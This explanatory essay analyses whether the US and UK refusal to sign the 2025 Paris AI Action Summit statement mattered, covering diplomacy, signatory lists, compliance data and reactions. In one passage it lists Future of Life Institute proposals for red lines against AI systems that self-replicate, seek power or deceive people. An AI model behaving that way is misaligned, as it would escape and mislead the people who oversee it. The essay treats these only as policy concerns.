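# Did It Matter That the United States and United Kingdom Did Not Sign the Paris AI Declaration?

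## What happened in Paris, and what do people disagree about?

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 governments and regional bodies endorsed its short closing text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement). The United States and the United Kingdom took part in the summit but did not sign. The statement is non-binding, so a government that endorses it takes a political position but accepts no legal duty and faces no penalty for ignoring it. Commentators have since disagreed about whether the two missing signatures mattered.

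### The summits before Paris

Paris was the third in a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain convened the first one to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of human control, and that the signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. These dangers are usually called frontier risk. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed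 two practical results: a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report, and the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British institute is called AISI, and its American counterpart is now CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio's panel presented an interim report there, and a wider group of AI companies made the Seoul commitments, pledging to publish and follow plans for managing severe risks from their models. Governments also agreed to link their safety institutes, and a ten-member network of institutes started work that November. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the leaders' declaration at Seoul had only 11 signatories,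 counting the EU, and that most were Western. All of them except the US and the UK went on to sign the Paris declaration.

France then changed the summit's name and focus. It hosted an "Action" summit for more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, after a "Safety" summit at Bletchley for about 100. The themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised "a week of tangible action" and a shift "from science fiction to reality", and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the discussion of risk. By his account, companies and researchers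 presented their safety work in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was relegated to a back room. "Excised" is a little strong, since one sentence of the Paris statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but CSIS also found that safety had moved to the side events.

### 10 and 11 February 2025

Diplomats had nearly finished the text before the summit opened. On 7 February, officials in Brussels sent EU governments a version that matches the final one almost word for word (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The only substantive change replaced a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance with a vaguer one taking note of discussions in other forums.

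Delegates were passing round a leaked copy of the statement on the first morning. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, the Times reported later that day that the US had set conditions that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text doesn't mention existential risk, but it cites the UN General Assembly and has a passage on AI's energy use. If the Times was right, the US had grounds to refuse before anyone gave a speech. That fits with a report on the news site PYMNTS, in which a source close to the organisers described the US abstention as expected.

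JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke on the second day, during his first trip abroad in office. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the hall, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and went on to make four points.

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US would be the partner of choice for other countries.
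- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs for workers.

Vance also attacked two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy. He warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away. But he was still open to some cooperation, saying that America did not want to "go it alone" and asking for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

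It was confirmed soon after the speech that neither country had signed, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. China, India, Japan, Canada and every EU member state had signed. Vance had already left when Macron closed the summit. Macron agreed that there was too much red tape but insisted that people would reject AI they could not trust, as Hallam (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

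The British government first said only that it signed what was in the national interest. It then told the press, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

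The United States gave no official reason for not signing. CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The objection to multilateralism, at least, became open policy a year later, when the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described "the rejection of global governance" as a theme of its delegation's remarks in New Delhi.

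The British government denied following the United States. A Downing Street spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US," and another statement said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". The two governments' stated reasons do differ, and the Law Gazette called them contrary. Britain objected that the text did too little on governance and security, while the US objected that it went too far in making multilateral commitments. However, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, a commentary from Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, judged that strategic alignment with the US was part of the British motive. A Labour MP quoted in The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025) thought Britain had little choice but to be "downstream of the US", because American companies might otherwise stop working with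 AISI. That motive is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence that the two governments agreed their refusals in advance.

### Who signed, and who else did not

Reported numbers of signatories run from 57 upwards, mostly because the French presidency issued two lists. The first, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered lines. Fifty-eight are for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 are for organisations, from the UN and the OECD to the AI company Hugging Face. The revised list drops the second Estonia, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 58 countries and two regional bodies. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published this version in English, and the French text, the Élysée's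 *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), has the same 60 names.

The two lists account for most of the press figures. The 57 states in Tasioulas and colleagues match the first list if Estonia is counted once. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the country total from the second. The BBC's "60 countries" counts the two regional bodies as countries. The figure of 61 in CSIS and in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* matches neither list, and may reflect a miscount or one more name. Neither list of 11 February accounts for a later total of 66, though it would be consistent with the Élysée's remark that day that more countries might still sign.

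The British and American absences drew the headlines, but a comparison with the Bletchley list turns up four more.

| Group | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| At Bletchley and on the Paris list | 22 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |
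| At Bletchley, missing from the Paris list | 6 | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| Joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, on the Paris list | 1 | New Zealand |
| New in Paris | 35 | 21 EU member states that had no separate seat at Bletchley, and 14 others, including Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Thailand |

The same six are missing from both French lists and from the Canadian copy, so a clerical error in one version is unlikely to explain their absence. But they may not all have refused. Ó hÉigeartaigh does write in a commentary that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had declined by the end of the second day, without naming them. For Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, there is no public statement of refusal comparable to the British one. A country can also be missing because its government had not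 cleared the text in time, or because it sent nobody with authority to sign. If the total did later reach 66, some of these four may be among the additions.

The comparison also weakens the claim of a Western walkout, because every other member of the G7 signed, as did Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and the whole of the EU. The rise from 28 countries to 58 overstates the growth in participation, since 21 of the newcomers are EU members that the EU had already represented at Bletchley.

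### A symbolic gesture or the end of a consensus

On one view, the refusal was purely symbolic. The Paris statement created no duties, so refusing to sign it released neither country from any. It dealt with digital divides, jobs and energy and barely mentioned frontier risk, so declining it hardly amounted to withdrawing from an agreement on frontier risk. Both countries remained signatories to the Bletchley Declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the British government disagreed with, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had itself urged countries not to sign. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argued more generally in Computer Weekly that the government events that matter are "the ones that result in institutions, money, change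 and delivery". He was talking about the new funds and open-source projects that France had backed in Paris, but the argument also applies to safety, where the institutions were the testing institutes and Bengio's report.

The opposing view is that the refusal ended Western agreement on frontier risk. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported at the time that the international consensus on regulating AI safely "looks to have been shattered". Tasioulas and colleagues argue that the decision not to sign was perhaps more significant than the text, and that the summit showed the leading democracies had no common position on regulating AI. Their concern is regulation in general, however, and they welcomed the move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats, so they offer limited support to anyone who regrets losing that focus. The weakness of the text also supports this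 view. Signing would have committed the two governments to very little, so their refusal suggests how they might respond to a more demanding text. Their roles in AI matter too. Britain had started the summit series, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary notes that the US and the UK between them host most of the leading companies trying to build human-level AI and have the strongest technical expertise on its security. An agreement on frontier risk that excludes them would therefore cover rather little frontier development. Signatories, though, treated Paris as a continuation of the earlier work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

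The two views lead to different expectations about what came next. If the refusal was symbolic, practical work should have continued much as before. The institutes should have kept testing models together, the expert report should still have appeared, and any changes should be explained by budgets, elections or the technology. Both governments should also have been willing to sign another non-binding text once the wording suited them, as they did with the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026.

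If the refusal ended a consensus, countries at later summits should have struggled to agree on any joint statement about frontier risk, the US should have left the institute network or neglected it, and Britain should have moved away from its European partners and towards Washington. But Donald Trump had returned to office only three weeks before the summit, so American policy would probably have shifted in 2025 whatever happened in Paris. A decline in cooperation therefore supports the second view only if evidence connects it to the refusal itself.

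## What could refusing to sign a non-binding statement change?

Refusing to sign the Paris statement can have consequences only if signing it would have had some. Nobody can take a government to court over the statement, so any consequences had to be political. They depended on what other governments would have expected of the US and the UK as signatories, and on what those governments concluded when the two refused. Political scientists have studied non-binding agreements for decades, mostly in finance and arms control. Since 1996, a research group in Toronto has scored each year how well governments keep such promises.

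### How a text without legal force can matter

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and explained their appeal in terms of reputation. A government that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping its promises. Informal promises are less visible and more equivocal, which is often what governments want. They can avoid ratification, settle quickly and quietly, and change or abandon the agreement later. Informal agreements can still settle serious matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

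The Paris statement fits this account badly, though, because Lipson limits the analysis to reciprocal exchanges, in which each side promises to do something later and might gain by cheating. The Paris signatories exchanged no such promises. So the theory gives good reason not to dismiss a text just because it is informal, but no particular reason to think that this one was important. A public statement can still have weaker effects, and the Paris text can be checked for four of them.

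A non-binding statement can give critics something to quote against the governments that signed it. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, never took legal effect because the US did not ratify it. As Lipson recounts, the Reagan administration still said it "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets kept to it too. In a 1984 report to Congress, President Reagan accused Moscow of breaking "political commitments" as well as legal ones. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had no legal force either, but dissidents in the Soviet bloc used its human rights passages against their own governments for years.

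The Paris statement would have given critics less to use against the governments that signed it. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories list "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities, and they want discussions of AI governance to cover gender equality and the protection of intellectual property. If the United States had signed, critics of the largest AI companies could have quoted the phrase about market concentration at Washington. Musicians and publishers in Britain, who were fighting a government proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, could have used the mention of intellectual property in the same way. Both governments avoided some awkward questions by refusing to sign, but campaigners did not lose much, because the phrases contain nothing measurable.

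Refusing to sign can also signal a government's intentions. Signing the Paris statement required so little that it revealed almost nothing about them, whereas refusing revealed more because the government passed up an easy gesture and accepted bad press for it. Signing a vague text can also mislead people. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a Basic Principles Agreement in 1972, which Lipson describes as vague and ambiguous. It seemed to show, wrongly, that the US accepted the Soviet idea of peaceful coexistence, and the political scientist Alexander George called its contents "a pseudoagreement". An American signature in Paris could have been similarly misleading. The new administration rejected much of the statement's language, and other governments might have gone on planning around a consensus that did not exist.

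Summit texts can also set the agenda for the next meeting. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, which gave the Seoul summit something to discuss. In Seoul, governments and companies agreed that the Paris summit would define red lines for AI, meaning levels of risk that would require an international response, TVC News reported. The Paris statement was drafted without such thresholds or a plan to set them later, so even the countries that signed it let the Seoul promise lapse. Its closing paragraph lists meetings in Kigali, Thailand and elsewhere, and China's World AI Conference in Shanghai, but not the next summit in the series, in India. The US and the UK therefore gave up no influence over a future agenda on frontier risk by refusing to sign, because the text did not set one.

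The last effect is on the coalition. A shared text, even a thin one, lets governments with different interests take a common position, and each refusal to sign makes the next one easier to justify. This is the most plausible way the refusal could have done harm, but also the hardest to judge from the statement, because the evidence is in how the same governments behaved at later meetings.

### Do governments keep non-binding promises?

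The best measurements of whether governments keep non-binding pledges cover the G7, whose leaders make many such pledges every year. The University of Toronto G7 Research Group's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 pledges that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance a year later was 80%, with Britain at 90% and the United States at 73%.

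These percentages are harder to interpret than the individual marks behind them. Analysts give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the pledge. They then average the marks and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100%, so a government that had started on every pledge and finished none would score 50%.

| | Full compliance | Partial | Failure or contrary action | Score |
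|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 4 | 0 | 90% |
| United States | 12 | 5 | 3 | 73% |

The three American failures concerned peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia and help for countries in debt. On the two pledges about artificial intelligence, which covered small businesses and energy supply, each country earned one full mark and one partial mark. Britain also has a good long-term record on digital pledges. *G7 France*, a briefing book for the 2026 summit in Évian, ranks it first, with 90% compliance. The book puts average compliance with 22 such pledges at 74%, a little below the 78% for all subjects.

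So governments do act on much of what they promise at summits, and Britain does so more than most, which suggests that non-binding texts have some value. But the scores are limited because volunteers choose which pledges to assess and score them from public sources. A more serious problem is that the scores cannot show that a pledge caused the action that followed, because governments tend to promise what they already intend to do. Measuring the effect of a promise would require comparing governments that made it with similar ones that did not, and the G7 scores cover only governments that made it.

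The wording of a pledge also greatly affects how well governments score on it. All eight members, counting the EU, got full marks for promising to "promote public and private investment" in quantum technology, which almost any government with a research budget does. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to produce a specific document, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with criteria for a minimum standard. The Paris statement mostly resembles the quantum pledge, so nearly every signatory would score well on it, and the US and the UK might too, even without having signed.

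One of the 20 pledges supports that guess. The Paris statement's first priority is to widen access to AI to reduce digital divides, and it cites the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles on technology that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. Four months after Paris, the G7 leaders promised to work with developing countries "to close digital divides, in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact". The US and the UK both made that promise, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave both full marks for keeping it. Refusing to sign the Paris text evidently did not stop either government from accepting its main ideas, or even its references to the UN, in another setting.

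### What did the Paris statement ask for, and what came of it?

The statement is about two pages long and has five provisions that someone could follow up. None has a budget or a deadline.

| Provision | What the signatories did in the text | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI platform | Announced that it had been launched | Unnamed "founding members" |
| Observatory on AI's energy use | Welcomed it | International Energy Agency |
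| Network of observatories on jobs | Recognised a need for shared knowledge, to be met through the network | Nobody named |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | Reaffirmed a commitment to start both | UN members, under the Global Digital Compact |
| Safety | Commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on information integrity and transparency | The signatories |

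**The public interest platform** became Current AI, a non-profit that funds open datasets, software and ways of auditing AI systems. According to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), it started with $400 million and nine partner countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The US and British governments are not among them, but neither are 49 of the 58 countries that signed the statement, so a signature was a poor guide to who would take part. Private American backers joined even though their government did not, and they make up five of the seven core partners: Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

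Progress since then has been slow. The partners aim to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported that in July 2026, 17 months after the launch, commitments stood at just over $400 million and the organisation had only just begun to spend. France had provided €100 million of that. Current AI had raised about a sixth of its target in more than a quarter of the time. Public money from Washington or London would have helped, but the statement did not ask signatories for any, and either government could have contributed without signing.

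The International Energy Agency put its Energy and AI Observatory online in April 2025, alongside a long report on how much electricity data centres use. The observatory is the clearest example of something in the declaration that was delivered, and the US and UK refusal to sign made no visible difference to it. Both countries belong to the agency, so they help pay for its work and can use the results. The signatories had only "welcomed" the observatory, which suggests that the agency did not need their approval to go ahead.

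The declaration is vaguest about the network of jobs observatories. It names no host or members and sets no date, and it is unclear how far the network has become a working body. Britain still signed a separate agreement in Paris on AI and the workforce. If the network has struggled, the lack of anyone responsible for running it is a more likely reason than the missing signatures.

The UN panel and dialogue both now exist. The General Assembly set up the dialogue through resolution 79/325, and governments held the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). They plan to meet again in New York in May 2027. The US and UK refusal to sign did not stop this work or obviously slow it.

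This is also the provision where an American signature had the best chance of mattering, because the US later voted against the panel's membership. Had it signed in Paris, other governments could have pointed out that it had "reaffirmed" a commitment to the panel a year earlier. But the US had already accepted the same commitment in the Global Digital Compact, under President Biden, and the Trump administration voted against the membership anyway. A second promise with the same wording would probably not have changed that vote.

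In the declaration's safety paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in "progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise only to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. Neither promise concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the paragraph contains no commitment on frontier risk that anyone could check. The absence of the US and the UK could hardly weaken it. Both had already signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which contained the substantive text on safety.

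The work begun at Bletchley continued without help from the Paris declaration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition of the expert review, came out a year after the Paris summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The countries at Bletchley had mandated the series, so it did not depend on who signed in Paris.

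### What Britain did sign

Britain signed other agreements in Paris, which makes its refusal look narrower than the headlines suggested. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that Britain had signed an agreement on AI's impact on the workforce, besides those on sustainability and cybersecurity. Clark did not name the documents, but the one on sustainability may have been the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a French-led group that Computer Weekly mentions among the summit's results. The three agreements overlap with two of the statement's five provisions, on energy and on jobs. Britain was willing to sign agreements on those subjects, so its objection must have been to something else in the text.

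*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a less favourable account of the summit from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the US and the UK refused agreements on global governance, military AI and algorithmic bias. This is compatible with Clark's answer, which covers different subjects, but it means Britain may have declined other documents besides the statement. The article also groups the two countries together throughout that list, while Clark's answer shows that Britain made its own choice on at least three agreements.

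Clark also said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators could not settle every part. If that is accurate, Britain took part in the drafting until late and gave up over particular passages, which would be some evidence that it did not simply wait to see what the United States would do. But a minister has good reason to describe events this way, and Clark did not identify the passages.

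### A promise with names and a deadline

The Seoul commitments were voluntary and legally unenforceable, like the Paris statement, but they were far more specific. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed them in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. In it, the company had to explain how it would measure those risks, what level it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to that level. The deadline was the Paris summit, so anyone could check on 10 February 2025 whether a company had published its framework.

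Many companies had published a framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. This does not mean that 60% of the 20 signatories complied, because the count combines first publications with revisions of older plans. It would also omit a company that published in 2024 and changed nothing the following year, even though that company had kept its promise.

The figure also does not show that the Seoul commitments caused the companies to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had issued frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind issued one a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three companies promised something they had already done. Companies that published late in 2025 may have been responding to other pressures. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July, and California passed a law in September requiring large developers to publish safety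 frameworks.

Still, the timing of some earlier publications is hard to explain without the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had nine months to publish their first frameworks, and all three did so in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit deadline they had agreed to. Neither the European code nor the Californian law existed then. The commitments probably determined when these companies published, and may be why some of them published at all.

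They had much less influence over what the plans contained. Each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them, and publishing a plan does not prove that a company follows it. Government follow-up was light. In July 2025 an MP asked what ministers were doing to make sure that companies honoured the Seoul commitments. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by them and that AISI was in discussions with all the major developers. Clark did not give a number or name a company that had failed to publish.

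This process continued while the United States and United Kingdom were refusing to sign the Paris statement. American companies published their plans in the same days that American officials were deciding not to sign, and British officials kept discussing those plans with the companies afterwards. The refusals did not release any company from its commitment, because the commitment did not depend on the Paris statement.

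Later diplomacy has also drawn more on the precise voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024 than on the broader Paris statement, which had three times as many signatories. On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, which produced a declaration on the safety of advanced models. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 process that began in Hiroshima and a meeting of the UN Security Council. The list does not include the statement that France itself had negotiated 21 months before.

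Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies signed the call. Five of them had also signed in Seoul: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul but did not sign this time. Only six countries joined: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Neither the US nor Britain signed, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Governments and companies had planned to define shared limits on risk in Paris in 2025, but there are still none.

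### Did France trade away safety language for an American signature?

A government can negotiate for weaker wording and then refuse to sign, leaving the other countries with a weaker document and nothing in return. If the United States did this in Paris, its involvement did harm, even though its signature would have been worth little. Those who call the refusal symbolic usually overlook this possibility because they consider only the finished text and not the negotiations.

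The suspicion rests on three conditions that the US reportedly set, which the RUSI commentary relayed from The Times. The published statement goes against two of them, on the UN and the environment. It cites the UN's General Assembly resolutions, Global Digital Compact and Sustainable Development Goals. Sustainability is in the title and among the six priorities, and the signatories support an international discussion on AI and the environment. If France and India were trying to get the US to sign, they met only one of its three reported conditions.

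Only the omission of existential risk matches what the US reportedly wanted. A simpler explanation than American pressure is that the organisers did not take the subject seriously. RUSI's commentator, Ó hÉigeartaigh, recalls that from the opening address onwards delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and the official press kit had used the same phrase. France had also chosen the summit's themes in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

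The Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "existential" either, so the Paris drafters could have repeated all its warnings about catastrophic harm and still met the American condition as The Times described it. They repeated none of them. They therefore removed more safety language than the US reportedly asked for, which is also easier to explain as a French preference than as a concession to Washington.

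The Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, and a nearly final text was circulating in Brussels by 7 February. American officials therefore had 18 days to make demands and have them met, which is short but not impossible, so there is a little room for doubt. A draft from before 20 January that contained Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm would be good evidence of a trade. Without such a draft, the most likely explanation is that the US asked for an omission the hosts had already decided on, then refused to sign because of the parts they would not remove.

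Britain's position makes a deliberate trade look even less sensible. According to Clark, British negotiators were asking for more attention to security in the same weeks that the Americans were reportedly asking for less mention of extreme risk. Stronger language on security would have answered one of the two objections Britain gave for not signing. If the French did hold that language back to please Washington, they may have lost the British signature as a result, and they did not get the American one.

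## How did safety researchers, civil society and companies react?

Safety researchers and campaigners, like British negotiators, thought the Paris statement contained too little on security, and some were pleased that the US and the UK had refused to sign. Others disliked the whole summit and paid little attention to the signatures. Press coverage tended not to distinguish between these reactions. Computer Weekly reported that the refusal had drawn "strong criticism from a range of voices", but only one of the six people it quoted plainly condemned the refusal.

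| Person | Organisation | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Dudfield | Full Fact, a fact-checking charity | The British refusal |
| Adam Leon Smith | BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT | Rich countries' failure to work together, "whether that's through a declaration or not" |
| Jeni Tennison | Connected by Data, a non-profit | Vance's speech, and Britain's unclear motive |
| Sandra Wachter | Oxford Internet Institute | The argument that regulation stifles innovation |
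| Gaia Marcus | Ada Lovelace Institute | The text of the statement |
| Mike Bracken | Public Digital | Nobody in particular; he thought the refusal should not overshadow the summit's new funds and institutions |

These differences affect what the criticism can show about the US and UK decisions not to sign. Critics who thought the statement was worthless had little reason to mind that two countries didn't sign it, and those who thought France had wasted the summit would have thought so even if 60 countries had signed instead of 58.

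### Criticism of the text

Some of the harshest comments came before either government had declined to sign. In the week before the summit, the newsletter Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January, almost identical to the final statement, and asked experts about it. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, dismissed the draft as "platitudes" and pointed out that it had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the draft's failure to deal with catastrophic risks as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Russell was criticising the document, not the later American and British decisions not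 to sign it.

Bradley also expected the refusal. He thought the wording on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made signing contrary to the new US administration's interests, and that if the US declined, "the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". So a former employee of the British institute was openly recommending alignment with Washington a few days before Downing Street denied any such alignment. His advice shows that the idea was circulating among people who knew the British policy world well, though not that ministers reasoned the same way.

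The Future of Life Institute went further than any of them and called on countries not to sign. By CSIS's account, it considered the declaration extremely vague and lacking in ambition. The institute had been much friendlier shortly before. On 6 February it published Bello (2025), *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, with a covering letter in which its leaders thanked Macron for "personal leadership" and for the summit's "clear focus on Action". The recommendations were specific:

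- Governments should agree red lines for five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.
- Companies should hand over their safety frameworks well before the summit, for the public to read, and accept checks by independent third parties.
- Two safety institutes from different countries should test an advanced model together and present what they found.
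- Chinese experts should have time in the ministerial session to explain their own work on safety.
- France should set up an independent foundation for public interest AI.

France did deliver the last of these, as Current AI, but the statement contained no red lines and no provision for outside checks, which were closer to the institute's central concern. The call not to sign follows fairly directly from this list, since the institute wanted a political commitment on frontier risk and judged that a text without one was worse than no text.

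Max Tegmark, the institute's president, explained why in a statement to Euronews, calling the declaration "appeasing words that lack substance" and a step backwards for international collaboration (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). He added that "this weakness led countries not to sign", which is half right at best. It fits Britain's explanation but not the reported American objections, one of which was to any mention of existential risk. A text that Tegmark liked might have gained Britain's signature but would have been even harder for the Trump administration to accept.

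*What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington who attended, divides critics of the declaration into two camps. It puts Tegmark and the British government in the camp that wanted more regulation, and Vance in the other. Knott also noticed that the declaration never mentions the International AI Safety Report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. That omission supports Tegmark's complaint. But grouping the British government with Tegmark relies entirely on the reasons ministers gave for refusing to sign, which several people doubted.

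The columnist Parmy Olson found the British explanation "more sensible" than the American one. Olson wanted the summit to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into a requirement to test new systems before release and share the results. She also wanted it to set a deadline for binding international law. After Vance's speech, the United States seems very unlikely to agree to any of this.

A second group of critics also found the text empty but wanted different things in it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms", meaning those researchers had already documented. He wanted more discussion of how smaller and poorer countries get access to computing power and fair terms from large technology companies. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique thought that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive"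 meant nothing until governments agreed on definitions. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories "just committed to talking more". Marcus complained to Computer Weekly that there were no tools for holding companies accountable for harm. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, welcomed the mention of information integrity but was disappointed that no concrete measures followed.

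France had moved the summit away from extreme risks partly to make room for subjects like these, but specialists in those subjects were still unimpressed. They were more positive about particular projects. Galissaire and Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, both looked forward to the energy observatory. Moës told Transformer it was an "important step forward" in line with recommendations his organisation had received during a consultation before the summit. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, considered it progress that the sustainability of AI had become a subject of international politics.

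A few writers defended the text because it said so little about extreme risk. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the change, as the first section noted. MacCarthy (2025), a Georgetown University professor, titled his commentary *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. An unsigned commentary on the trade and development site eTrade for all called the summit "a triumph of clarity and purpose" for turning from speculative dangers to jobs, competition and the public good. It also observed that the safety paragraph merely "notes" commitments, which in diplomatic language is only just short of ignoring them. The text's defenders and its fiercest critics, including Tegmark, agreed that the drafters had dropped Bletchley's main subject, and disagreed only about whether that was good.

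### Criticism of the refusal, and support for it

The clearest objection to the refusal itself came from Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Dudfield, the charity's head of AI, warned that the British government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI. Full Fact works on misinformation, and it had more reason than most to care about the declaration because information integrity was one of only two subjects on which the safety paragraph promised further work. Dudfield's warning was a forecast made on the day of the refusal, before there could be any evidence of harm.

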